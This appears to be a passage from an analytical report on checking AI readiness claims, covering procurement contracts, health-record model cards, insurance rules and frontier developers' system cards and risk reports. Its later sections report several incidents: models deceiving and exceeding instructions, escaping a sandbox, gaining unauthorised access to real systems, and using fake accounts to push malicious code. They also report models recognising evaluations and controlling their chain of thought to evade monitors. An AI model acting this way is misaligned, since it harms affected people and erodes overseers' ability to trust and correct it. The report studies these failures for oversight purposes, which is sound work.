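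TechInformed describes a Gartner survey of 1,303 respondents in which the best-performing organisations reported positive returns on 81% of their AI projects. They also tracked returns continuously and regularly stopped weak projects. These practices may have improved their results, but stopping weak projects can also raise the percentage by removing failures from the count. The low performers did not know the return on 29% of their projects.

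None of these surveys followed projects from the start. To measure a failure rate, researchers would need to take a random sample of new projects, each with a goal set in advance, and check every one a year or two later, including those that companies had dropped.

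## Purchase contracts and disclosure rules

Researchers can seldom set a goal in advance for someone else's AI project, but a buyer can use the purchase contract to set one, and to settle who will measure the system and what happens if it falls short. *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), a memorandum from the US Office of Management and Budget, lists many of the important terms. It sets out what federal agencies' AI contracts must cover but leaves the exact wording to the agencies.

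### Tying acceptance and payment to results

An acceptance test is most useful if it runs on the buyer's own data. OMB requires agencies that run their own evaluations to choose the data themselves. The data should resemble what the system will process in use. The vendor should not have access to them, because it could tune its product to the test cases.

The pass mark has to allow for chance variation in test results. Suppose a hospital had agreed to buy Epic's first sepsis model if it passed a test on 1,400 local admissions, 100 of them with sepsis. If the pass mark were 0.76, the lowest AUC Epic reported, a model whose true AUC was exactly 0.76 would fail about half the time by chance. If the pass mark were 0.70, Hanley and McNeil's formula implies that the same model would pass about 98% of the time, and a model with a true AUC of 0.63, the Michigan result, would pass about 1% of the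 time. The contract would also have to define sepsis and exclude scores produced after treatment began, or the vendor could choose rules that made the test easier to pass.

Paying a vendor for results encourages it to improve performance in the field, but also to raise whatever number the contract names, even if that doesn't help customers. The imaginary bank's chatbot ended 8,000 of 10,000 chats a month without a transfer, but 2,000 of those customers phoned later. If the bank paid $1 for each chat without a transfer, the vendor would get $8,000 a month, including $2,000 for customers it had not helped. It could earn up to $2,000 more by hiding the transfer button. Paying only for customers who do not make contact again within a month would remove most of this incentive. Customers who gave up would still count as successes, so the bank would also need to call a random sample and ask whether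 their problems were solved.

OMB tells agencies to check that a payment measure reflects the outcome they want and that they can measure performance before the system arrives. Medicare's WISeR trial does poorly on the first check because it pays vendors a share of the spending they prevent. Commonwealth Bank made the second kind of mistake when it cut jobs after crediting its bot with reducing calls, without properly checking the total workload.

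### Audits, updates and exit

An audit clause lets the buyer keep testing after launch. Under OMB's rules, an agency must be able to evaluate a system regularly, for example every quarter, and the vendor must provide the necessary access and time. If the vendor does the testing instead, its results must be detailed enough for others to verify or reproduce them, where feasible.

OMB also bars contracts that would stop agencies from "internally disclosing" how the vendor tests its system or the results. This protects an official who wants to warn colleagues, but it doesn't help a city or hospital considering the same product. Letting the agency publish the results would help those buyers. The contract could give the vendor 30 days to respond before publication, but it should not let the vendor edit the results. The FTC alleged that Evolv had worked with its testers to remove negative findings.

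Audits can also cover how people use the system's output. *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a blog post by Nonalgorithmic, reports that the software in the WISeR trial in Texas approved 62% of requests, and that the approval rate rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed the rest. Clinicians approved about 58% of the requests that the software had not. The software may have been designed to pass on every doubtful case, so this does not prove that it was wrong. A sudden fall in that 58% could mean that clinicians had begun to defer to the software, so it would have been useful for CMS to require vendors to publish the figure every month. The trial's figures became public only through a public records lawsuit.

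A vendor may change a product soon after the buyer accepts it. OMB encourages agencies to require that each new version meet a performance standard before launch, and that the vendor return to the old version if the new one fails. It also asks them to consider requiring notice of new AI features, which gives the buyer time to run the old and new versions on the same saved cases. If a chatbot answers 480 of 500 test questions correctly and an update raises this to 485, the update might have corrected 17 answers and made 12 others wrong. If all 12 concern refunds, an airline should probably refuse the update even though the total has improved. Quarterly tests would miss such errors for up to three months, so it is better to test at every change.

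Liability terms determine whether the buyer or the vendor bears a loss. The tribunal made Air Canada compensate Jake Moffatt, and whether the airline could recover the money from a chatbot supplier would have depended on its contract. A vendor that must cover such losses has a reason to test its product before selling it. But software contracts often cap the vendor's liability at roughly what the buyer has paid, so a hospital facing a much larger claim could recover only part of it from the vendor.

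In several of the cases, a promise to disclose bad news would have been more useful. The vendor would promise that it had told the buyer about every test result and serious complaint relevant to the intended use, and that it would report new ones. IBM had a list of unsafe recommendations in 2017. Under such a term, withholding that list from customers would have breached the contract even if no patient had been harmed.

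Monitoring is of limited use to a buyer that cannot easily cancel or change vendors. OMB requires contract terms that make it easier to change vendors, such as portable data, help with the handover, and rights to code produced under the contract. Agencies should also decide in advance, where practicable, what would make them stop using a system. Some of Evolv's customers could cancel only because of the FTC settlement. A school could have avoided relying on the settlement with a clause that let it cancel if the scanner missed too many hidden test weapons.

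### Objections to demanding terms

Small buyers often lack the staff to run these tests and the bargaining power to insist on them. A small hospital may need months to collect enough cases for a test, and a large vendor can afford to lose the hospital's business. Small buyers could negotiate as a group and share a standard contract. The federal government is building a collection of purchasing resources that may include standard clauses and negotiated prices, but OMB's memorandum makes it available only to executive branch agencies. Sharing the standard clauses with counties and hospitals would cost very little.

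Vendors also cite trade secrets, but this is a weak objection to acceptance tests, which need only the system's answers. The Dutch researchers found Watson's conflicts with their national guideline by entering invented patients, without seeing its code. The objection is stronger when a buyer wants training data or design details. This information can help explain a failure, as it did with the kidney model, but a buyer deciding only whether to pay can leave the explanation to the vendor.

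Testing also delays useful tools, and the delay can do real harm. When the White House (2025) announced the new policies, Greg Barbaccia of the Office of the Federal Chief Information Officer blamed agencies' slow adoption of AI largely on "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes". The Nairobi study suggests the AI tool avoided one treatment error in about every 14 visits, so a similar clinic with 1,000 visits a month might make about 70 extra errors for each month it waited to adopt the tool.

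The risk of delay is a good argument for quick tests. Two weeks of admissions would have been enough for a test at Michigan, and a buyer can run one that short while the lawyers are still negotiating. The worst delays come from approving one version at a time, because a frontier model may be out of date before it is approved. A buyer could instead approve the test and accept any version that passes it.

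### What federal agencies must do

OMB's memorandum covers contracts from solicitations issued since 30 September 2025 and renewals of older contracts since then. It does not apply to intelligence agencies, national security systems or common commercial products that include some AI, such as word processors. When agencies compare proposals, they must test the products "to the greatest extent practicable". The terms on independent evaluation are mandatory, but those on new versions and features are only recommended.

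These recommendations matter because vendors often add AI to software the buyer already has. Epic offered its sepsis model inside its record system, so a hospital could adopt it without a new purchase. A rule that takes effect when an agency asks for bids can miss such a product unless the vendor has to disclose it.

A companion memorandum, M-25-21, sets stricter requirements for "high-impact" AI, whose output is the main basis for decisions that significantly affect matters such as people's rights, safety or access to government services. Agencies must test these systems before use and assess their likely impact. According to the National Law Review, they must also provide human oversight and a way to appeal, and must pause or stop any use that does not comply. Agencies can waive the minimum practices, but must publicly report each waiver and the reason for it.

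The nH Predict dispute shows a weakness in the definition of high-impact AI. An agency with a similar tool could avoid the safeguards by arguing, as UnitedHealth does, that physicians make the decisions, even if the tool's estimates influenced when staff questioned a patient's stay.

The testing requirement would have exposed Innovaccer's unfinished website before WISeR launched. But CMS invited applications in the summer of 2025, before the memorandum applied to new solicitations, and it is unclear whether WISeR's agreements count as purchases.

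In December 2025, OMB issued another memorandum, M-26-04, which requires contracts for large language models to include principles of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. A model could satisfy both principles and still be unfit for the job an agency wants it to do.

### Facts about predictive tools in health records

Contracts mostly inform the parties that sign them. Disclosure rules can reach more people, but several of the main ones were about to change or had not yet taken effect in early December 2026:

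| Rule | Who it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| HTI-1 requirements for predictive tools | Developers of certified health-record software | In force until 28 December 2026 |
| Medicare data on denials by service | Medicare Advantage insurers | Pilot, with a requirement expected from 2027 |
| California's Senate Bill 1120 | Health insurers that use AI to review care | In force since January 2025 |
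| EU AI Act's high-risk duties | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | Due in December 2027 or August 2028 |

HTI-1 is a rule from the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which certifies health record software for US hospitals. Since January 2025, the rule has required such software to offer users 31 facts about any predictive tool it includes, a set often called a model card. The facts include who built and funded the tool, its intended use, its training data, its known risks, and its performance. Developers must also manage the tool's risks.

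If this rule had existed when Epic released its first sepsis model, a good description of the training data should have shown a careful buyer that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes. But the card could not have included the AUC of 0.63, because nobody had measured it yet. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists external validation results as a disclosure item only where they are available, and Mondaq's *ONC Final Rule on Health Data Technology and Interoperability Focuses on AI* explains that the software must indicate when certain information is missing. The rule would not have required a local test, but a blank for external validation would have been a good reason to run one.

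In October 2026 ONC issued another rule, HTI-5, which removes both the cards and the risk management requirement. It takes effect on 28 December, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*. The whole rule will save an estimated $1.55 billion in compliance costs (Pennic, 2026, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*), but only part of that comes from removing the cards, because the rule also drops 14 of the 60 certification criteria. ONC had originally proposed to drop 34 criteria, by the California Attorney General's count (2026), so it kept 20 of those. It still removed the cards, which the Attorney General likened to nutrition labels, although most of the people who commented on them wanted to keep them.

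ONC explained its reasons in the December 2025 proposal. Developers had reported that most clinicians lacked the time or technical background to use the information. ONC knew of no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had opened a card, or that the cards had led anyone to test a model on local data or remove a bad one. In 2024 it had estimated that transparency could save up to $3 billion over ten years by helping hospitals choose better sepsis models, but it now concluded that such benefits were not appearing.

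ONC was right that it lacked evidence, but we can't infer much from that about whether the cards worked. They had been available for less than a year, and the estimate covered ten. A hospital might need most of a year to replace one sepsis model. There was also little reason to expect people to read the cards much at the bedside. ONC's *Decision support* page explains that hospitals could limit some of these functions to a small group of users, and some commenters pointed out that the real readers were the staff who buy and oversee software. ONC could have asked developers to count how often those people opened a card.

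Developers had a fairer complaint about unequal treatment. HTI-1 covered companies that sell certified record software but not the many others that sell similar tools. It would probably not have applied to Watson for Oncology, for example, which IBM sold as a separate product. The unequal treatment could also be a reason to cover more companies, but ONC said its legal powers were limited.

A hospital can still ask in its contract for the 31 facts, as Nonalgorithmic recommends, and ask for them again at every update. This should work for large hospitals. Small hospitals gained the most from a rule that gave them this information without a negotiation, and they will have the most trouble replacing it.

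### Denial data and state insurance laws

Medicare began a pilot in 2026 to collect data on prior authorization for each plan and type of service. KFF reports that Medicare expects to require these data from 2027, but that they will not be available for several years.

Such data would have revealed the rise in UnitedHealthcare's nursing-facility denials before the Senate investigation did, but not whether nH Predict contributed to it. To determine that, regulators would at least need to know which company reviewed each request and whether it used the tool. HHS OIG has recommended that Medicare collect data on individual requests, including the service and the contractor.

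Data on individual requests also show patterns that are missing from totals. In the inspector general's sample, insurers denied 40% of requests for skilled nursing care from people who already lived in nursing homes, compared with 11% for everyone else. Denial rates ranged from 0.4% at one insurer to 23% at another. Someone choosing a Medicare Advantage plan would probably want to know each insurer's denial rate, although a low rate may also mean that an insurer's members send it easier requests.

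State laws mostly regulate how insurers use AI and require little public disclosure. Under California's Senate Bill 1120, only a licensed clinician may deny care as medically unnecessary. An insurer's AI software must consider the patient's medical history and circumstances, and may not rely solely on data about a group. State regulators can inspect the software. Arizona, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas passed related laws in 2025.

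The ban on relying solely on group data seems to closely fit nH Predict, which bases its estimates on similar patients. But federal law generally overrides state rules for Medicare Advantage plans, as it did for most of the claims in the Lokken case, so California's law would not have helped those patients. The law is more relevant to Cigna's PxDx system if Cigna used that system for ordinary private insurance. Requiring a clinician to decide would not reveal whether doctors approved denials in batches, since each denial would still carry a doctor's name, but an inspector could quickly find out by asking for the time of each decision.

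### The EU's delayed duties

The EU AI Act's heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems. They include risk management, data quality, transparency and human oversight, according to Pinsent Masons' *Rules on ‘high-risk’ AI to be delayed under EU ‘omnibus’ deal*. Providers, the companies that develop these systems or sell them under their own name, must state in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and how they measured its accuracy. Deployers, the organisations that use the systems, must follow those instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system and monitor how it works.

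Most of these duties were due to apply from August 2026. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus postponed them when it took effect on 27 July, days before the deadline. Loyens & Loeff's *Extended deadlines for high-risk AI systems* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI used as a safety component in products already subject to EU safety law. The delay is meant to leave time for technical standards, which companies need in order to know what compliance involves.

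A sepsis model sold as a medical device would probably fall under the later date. The duty to state accuracy would not have helped in Epic's case, because Epic did report an AUC. The deployer's duty to monitor might have helped more, but only if hospitals had measured missed cases as well as alerts.

A European version of WISeR would probably count as high-risk too, since the Act covers public authorities' decisions about who can receive essential benefits and services, including healthcare. It is less clear whether a private insurer's version of nH Predict would, because the Act's entry on health insurance covers risk assessment and pricing, and reviewing whether a patient may stay in a nursing facility is arguably neither.

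### Whether buyers act on what they learn

The cases offer only scattered evidence that disclosure changes what buyers do. Rigshospitalet tested Watson and did not buy it. Epic changed its sepsis model after the Michigan researchers published their results, but more than 100 organisations still had the old version four years later. Many schools kept their Evolv scanners after the FTC's action. Buyers may respond more to their own tests, which they run to answer a question they already have, and publicity may affect sellers more than buyers.

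There is even less evidence on model cards. *Appendix C — ONC HTI-1*, an online guide, reports that several large academic medical centres adopted the card format for their AI oversight, without naming them. More hospitals tested most of their predictive models in 2024 than in 2023, but the cards are unlikely to explain much of the increase because they became compulsory only in 2025.

An inexpensive experiment could help show whether disclosure changes purchasing decisions. Researchers could ask 200 hospital purchasing teams to assess the same sepsis model, and give a random half of them a card showing that nobody had validated it externally. If 30% of the teams without the card and 50% of those with it asked for a local test, that would be good evidence that the card changes decisions, at least when teams are handed it directly. A study of this size would have about an 80% chance of detecting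 that difference.

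## Readiness claims by frontier AI developers

Hospitals may soon have to ask for a predictive tool's model card, but frontier AI developers publish long reports on their models without being asked. Anthropic, for example, published more than 200 pages with the version of Claude it released in September 2026.

A developer that releases a model makes two readiness claims: that the model is useful for certain kinds of work, and that its risks are acceptable. Evidence for the first claim can count against the second. For example, a model that is better at finding software flaws helps both the people who fix them and the people who exploit them. Buyers can test usefulness on their own work, but few can test for catastrophic risks, which fall mostly on other people.

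### The evidence in a system card

The report that comes with a new model, called a system card, describes its capabilities, tests, risks and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) of 1 September covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. These are the same model, but Mythos has looser safeguards and only approved users can get it. Version 5.2 replaced them in November. The September card contains this evidence:

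| | Claim of usefulness | Claim of acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|
| Main evidence | Benchmarks in coding, science, office work and healthcare | Tests of dangerous abilities, simulated temptations to misbehave, monitoring of use inside Anthropic |
| Who produced it | Mostly Anthropic | Mostly Anthropic, with some outside testers, including METR |
| What outsiders cannot see | The training data | Parts of the risk report behind the card |

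Anthropic reports that the model beat its predecessors on most benchmarks and matched or exceeded Fable 5 on coding tasks at about half the cost. Some results were worse. When asked factual questions from memory, the model attempted more of them than the older Mythos 5 did, and so gave more right answers and more wrong ones. A company whose staff cannot check the answers might prefer Mythos 5.

Product announcements are less balanced. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the new model solved two open problems in the physics of black holes and put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into computer-checkable form in 30 hours. The results are impressive, but a buyer also needs to know how many attempts failed.

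Anthropic judges that Mythos 5.1 could help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. When Anthropic monitored staff use, it found the model working around safety controls in fewer than 0.01% of the responses it checked, a rate that could still mean almost 1,000 cases in 10 million responses. Anthropic also tested whether the model could run an influence campaign, but called the results inconclusive because scores were near the maximum and the targets were simulated people.

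IBM kept its list of Watson's unsafe recommendations private, so Anthropic's openness about bad results is an improvement. But Anthropic describes its training data only as a proprietary mix of sources, and *Behold Mythos!* lists the size, architecture and training methods of Fable 5 as undisclosed. Without access to the training data, a buyer cannot check whether it included any of the benchmark questions.

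It is also hard to tell what result would have led Anthropic to a different conclusion. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the November card, quotes from a biology exercise in which experts worked with the model. Graders estimated that the experts would have needed 15 working days to produce the same reports without it, up from 8.4 days for another recent Claude model. Mowshowitz agrees that this did not cross Anthropic's threshold for the more serious kind of biological risk, but asks how high the number would have had to be. A buyer would object to an acceptance test without a pass mark for the same reason.

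### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic also publishes a risk report every few months. The August edition, *Risk Report* (2026), covers misalignment, which means a model acting against the intentions of its developers or users. It claims, among other things, that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe misalignment throughout a model is very unlikely to have escaped notice, and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from the misalignment Anthropic knows about. Anthropic had rated this risk "very low" in February. In August it raised the rating to "low" because its models had been involved in several cybersecurity incidents, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026).

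In October, three METR researchers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), assessed the argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that their own methods would detect a higher risk.

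These conclusions are compatible, because a badly misaligned model may be too weak to cause a catastrophe. But a judgment based on a model's weakness no longer applies once a stronger model arrives. The review covered the models Anthropic had in July, and by the time it came out, Fable 5.1 had been on sale for seven weeks.

METR's reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and described their review as relatively lightweight. Examples missing from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither, and METR kept its conclusions after hearing the company's comments.

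Anthropic gave METR much more access for a second project, on how far AI is speeding up the company's own research, but then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes the company as saying the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a legitimate aim, and METR was free to disclose the redactions and whether its findings depended on them. But readers cannot check the redacted evidence themselves, so they now have to trust METR instead of Anthropic.

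The second project also led to a disagreement over a threshold. Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research is a doubling of the pace of AI progress from before AI began to help. Anthropic had concluded, with less confidence than before, that it had not reached this threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. According to Mowshowitz, METR estimated the speedup inside Anthropic at about 1.9 times, possibly as much as 3. When the best estimate is that close to the threshold and that uncertain, the decision depends on who gets the benefit of the doubt. If the threshold is meant as an early warning, a plausible crossing should probably be enough to trigger it. Anthropic decided in November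 that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold either, and Mowshowitz objected.

### OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. On 28 September, after a report in the Wall Street Journal, it confirmed that it would not. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model had shown what OpenAI considered high levels of deception. It would also go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back for instructions.

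Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, reports that GPT-6.1 Astra was expected to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at handling tasks without human help. A customer who compared the two on finished tasks might well have preferred the version OpenAI rejected. As a model does more work unsupervised, it matters more whether it stays within its instructions and reports honestly on what it did.

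The decision is some evidence that OpenAI's tests can stop a release. There is no such evidence for Medicare's checks on Innovaccer. The decision also had a commercial cost. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were both expected to sell shares to the public. In August OpenAI had paused some model work over safety concerns, days after Anthropic insisted that its own measures were strong enough to continue. To judge how strict OpenAI's standard was, an outsider would need to compare GPT-6.1 Astra's test scores with those of the models that passed.

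A developer that releases models often loses less by rejecting one version. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra and two smaller models that same month, so its customers already had something new. But frequent attempts also make it more likely that a bad model will pass testing. If a test wrongly passes a bad model 10% of the time, and a developer submits five bad versions in turn, the chance that at least one passes is about 41%. The danger is greater if the developer trains each version to avoid the failures found in the last one, because the model may learn to pass that test without becoming safer overall. Withholding some tests from the training team would reduce this problem.

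A model also needs to be ready before its public release. Anthropic's staff were already heavily using an unreleased model, called Model 2 in the risk report, to write software and generate training data. OpenAI now requires models like Astra to pass an alignment evaluation before its own staff can use them. After a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI also paused some training for two weeks in the summer to strengthen its isolation and monitoring.

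### Lessons that carry over

Outside testers are useful even to a company with far more expertise than a hospital. During external testing, a partner saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in its sandbox (the isolated environment meant to contain it) and read files outside the sandbox.

Anthropic searched about 141,000 test transcripts and found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The search had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, and staff noticed the omission only while gathering material requested by METR, an outside organisation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

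However, testing for catastrophic risk requires a closer relationship with the developer than testing for usefulness. The Danish and Dutch doctors could evaluate Watson from its answers alone, while METR needs internal records that Anthropic can refuse to share. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too small to check the company, has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke, and is too close to it socially. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Its willingness to criticise Anthropic in public is evidence of independent judgment, but does not answer the objection about authority. A regulator with a legal right to the records would not need Anthropic's permission to see them.

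Stated conditions of use matter as much here as they did for Epic's model. Anthropic specifies whether each test used Fable or Mythos, and the results can differ greatly. A security company that buys Fable on the basis of Mythos's scores may find that Fable's safeguards block some of its legitimate work, as Anthropic warns. A test that finds misbehaviour with those safeguards switched off does not show how often Fable's customers would see the same misbehaviour.

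The need for monitoring also applies to frontier developers, and the monitors themselves need testing. In its August report, Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in an automatic filter against chemical and biological misuse, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). A developer could send its filters a few forbidden requests every day, through each route that customers use, and would probably discover a gap like this within days.

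### Lessons that need changing

A hospital could check whether Epic's model did its one job, but a frontier model has no single intended use. Anthropic's September card includes benchmarks for legal work, spreadsheets, protein design and medical questions, and no developer could run a field trial for every occupation. The trials in Oxford and Nairobi found that the same model can fail to help one group of users but help another. The developer can reasonably vouch for a model's general abilities and known weaknesses, but the company that deploys it for a particular use has to make and test the claim that it is ready for that use.

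Versions also change too quickly for most trials. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, 5.1 on 1 September and 5.2 on 9 November, so each of the first two was its latest Fable model for 10 to 12 weeks. At that pace, a one-year trial would span four or five versions. The evidence for a single version can also change. Two days after publishing its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, Anthropic corrected the configuration named in several figures and the effort setting given for one result. A deployer should be able to rerun its saved test cases within a day and should record the settings behind every result.

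When many companies use the same model, a fault can be common overall but too rare for any one of them to notice. Suppose 2,000 companies each use a model 1,000 times a month, and it makes a dangerous mistake once in 100,000 uses. The mistake would occur 20 times a month in total, but a typical company would see it only about once in eight years. No local test of reasonable size would find it. Deployers would have to report incidents to the developer or a regulator, who could notice the pattern and warn everyone. Having many users also makes thorough central testing cheaper per user, which gives general-purpose models an advantage over products that every hospital must investigate alone.

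### Models that recognise tests

A frontier model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently, whereas a sepsis model gives the same patient the same score whether or not anyone is evaluating it. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) tested whether models could tell transcripts of tests from those of real use. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, had an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. This ability makes good behaviour in tests harder to interpret, although a model that can recognise a test will not necessarily act on it.

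The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The testers deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without its cyber safeguards. In 9 of 43 runs, it took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). It used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. With so few runs, the true rate of unsanctioned actions under those conditions could plausibly be between 11% and 35%.

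Newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this is due to improved training or the models' awareness of being evaluated. If it is due to awareness, some of the improvement could disappear in real use.

Tests can understate misbehaviour if a model recognises them. In an invented example, a model recognises 90% of tests and never misbehaves in those, but misbehaves in 5% of the tasks it doesn't recognise as tests. Testers would see misbehaviour in only 0.5% of their runs. In 300 runs, they would have a 22% chance of seeing none, and would then conclude by the rule of three that the rate was below 1%. Thousands more tests of the same kind would bring their estimate closer to 0.5%, still far below the 5% rate in tasks the model doesn't recognise as tests.

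Mistaking reality for a test can be dangerous too. In the four incidents that Anthropic found in its own transcripts, Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but an outside evaluation company had misconfigured the environment and left it connected to the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames poor operational security and the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task. A model working in a customer's network could also convince itself that it is in a simulation.

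AISI or Anthropic could investigate the dispute by giving models several versions of the same task, from an obvious exercise to one copied from real work. If models misbehaved more as the task became more realistic, a likely explanation would be that they recognised the less realistic versions as tests. Monitoring real use avoids this problem, but it often relies on reading the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. OpenAI acknowledges that GPT-6 Astra has become better at controlling what appears in its chain of thought and can sometimes evade monitors under adversarial conditions. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was also among its most capable models at controlling its chain of thought, and took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. Anthropic's risk report lists undetected test awareness as a limitation of the whole assessment.

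### Disclosure duties and the FTC's inquiry

Some of this disclosure is compulsory. The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since August 2026. Developers must publish a summary of their training content and inform companies that build products on their models about the models' capabilities and limits. Developers of the most powerful models must also test for and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents to the authorities. Much of this information never reaches the public. These rules do not entitle a hospital that buys a finished product to see what the model's developer told the product's maker.

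California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026 and requires more public disclosure. When developers release a new frontier model, they must publish a report that states its intended uses and any general restrictions on its use. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how much outside evaluators were involved. Developers may redact trade secrets but must describe and justify the redactions as far as they can. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days.

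The law bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. It defines catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Advice that harms patients one at a time would not meet that definition, and the ban would not cover inflated claims about a system's usefulness.

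Definitions can also differ between a developer's own documents. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), published in May, explains how the company's practices fit the Californian law and the EU's code of practice. It states that the older Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI has kept, may define catastrophic risk differently. Anyone comparing two statements that a risk is low should first check that they concern the same risk.

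In the US, claims that these laws don't cover fall mainly under consumer protection law. In mid-October the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations, as part of an inquiry that began in the summer. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the agency wanted documents on incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. According to Axios, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives later that month and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic said that the inquiry could lead to significant costs and changes to how it designs its models. The FTC has announced no findings against either company.

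The inquiry could test whether the FTC's evidence rule for advertisers works for safety claims. Workado's 98.3% was a measurement the FTC could compare with published results, but "low risk" is a judgment about events that have not happened, so it would be hard to prove false. The FTC would have a stronger case against a specific statement, such as a claim that a filter was running when it was not, or against a company whose internal evidence contradicted what it told customers.

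### Whether older failures are a good guide

There is a serious argument that the lessons of Watson and Epic's first model mostly don't apply to frontier models. Current models routinely read the medical shorthand that Watson struggled with, and Epic's first model was a simple formula. METR (2026) reported in June that AI agents could recreate complex programs without seeing the source code, a task that would take people weeks. Someone who rejected AI agents for freelance projects in October 2025 would have had to reconsider about a year later.

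The argument is right about failures that came from weak technology, and what Watson could not do is a poor basis for predicting what a 2027 model will be unable to do. The argument has less force for failures that came from how people bought, paid for or described a system. A more capable model would not have stopped Commonwealth Bank from ignoring its total call volume, and a vendor paid for denials could use such a model to write more persuasive denials.

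Rapid progress also makes a developer's claim that its models are useful easier to believe, but its claim that their risk is low harder to support. Tasks that last year's model failed may be easy for this year's. But METR accepted that the risk from Anthropic's July models was low mainly because those models could not do enough damage, and each improvement in capability weakens that reason. Developers will then need better evidence that their models are aligned and that their safeguards work, which METR found the least convincing part of Anthropic's case.
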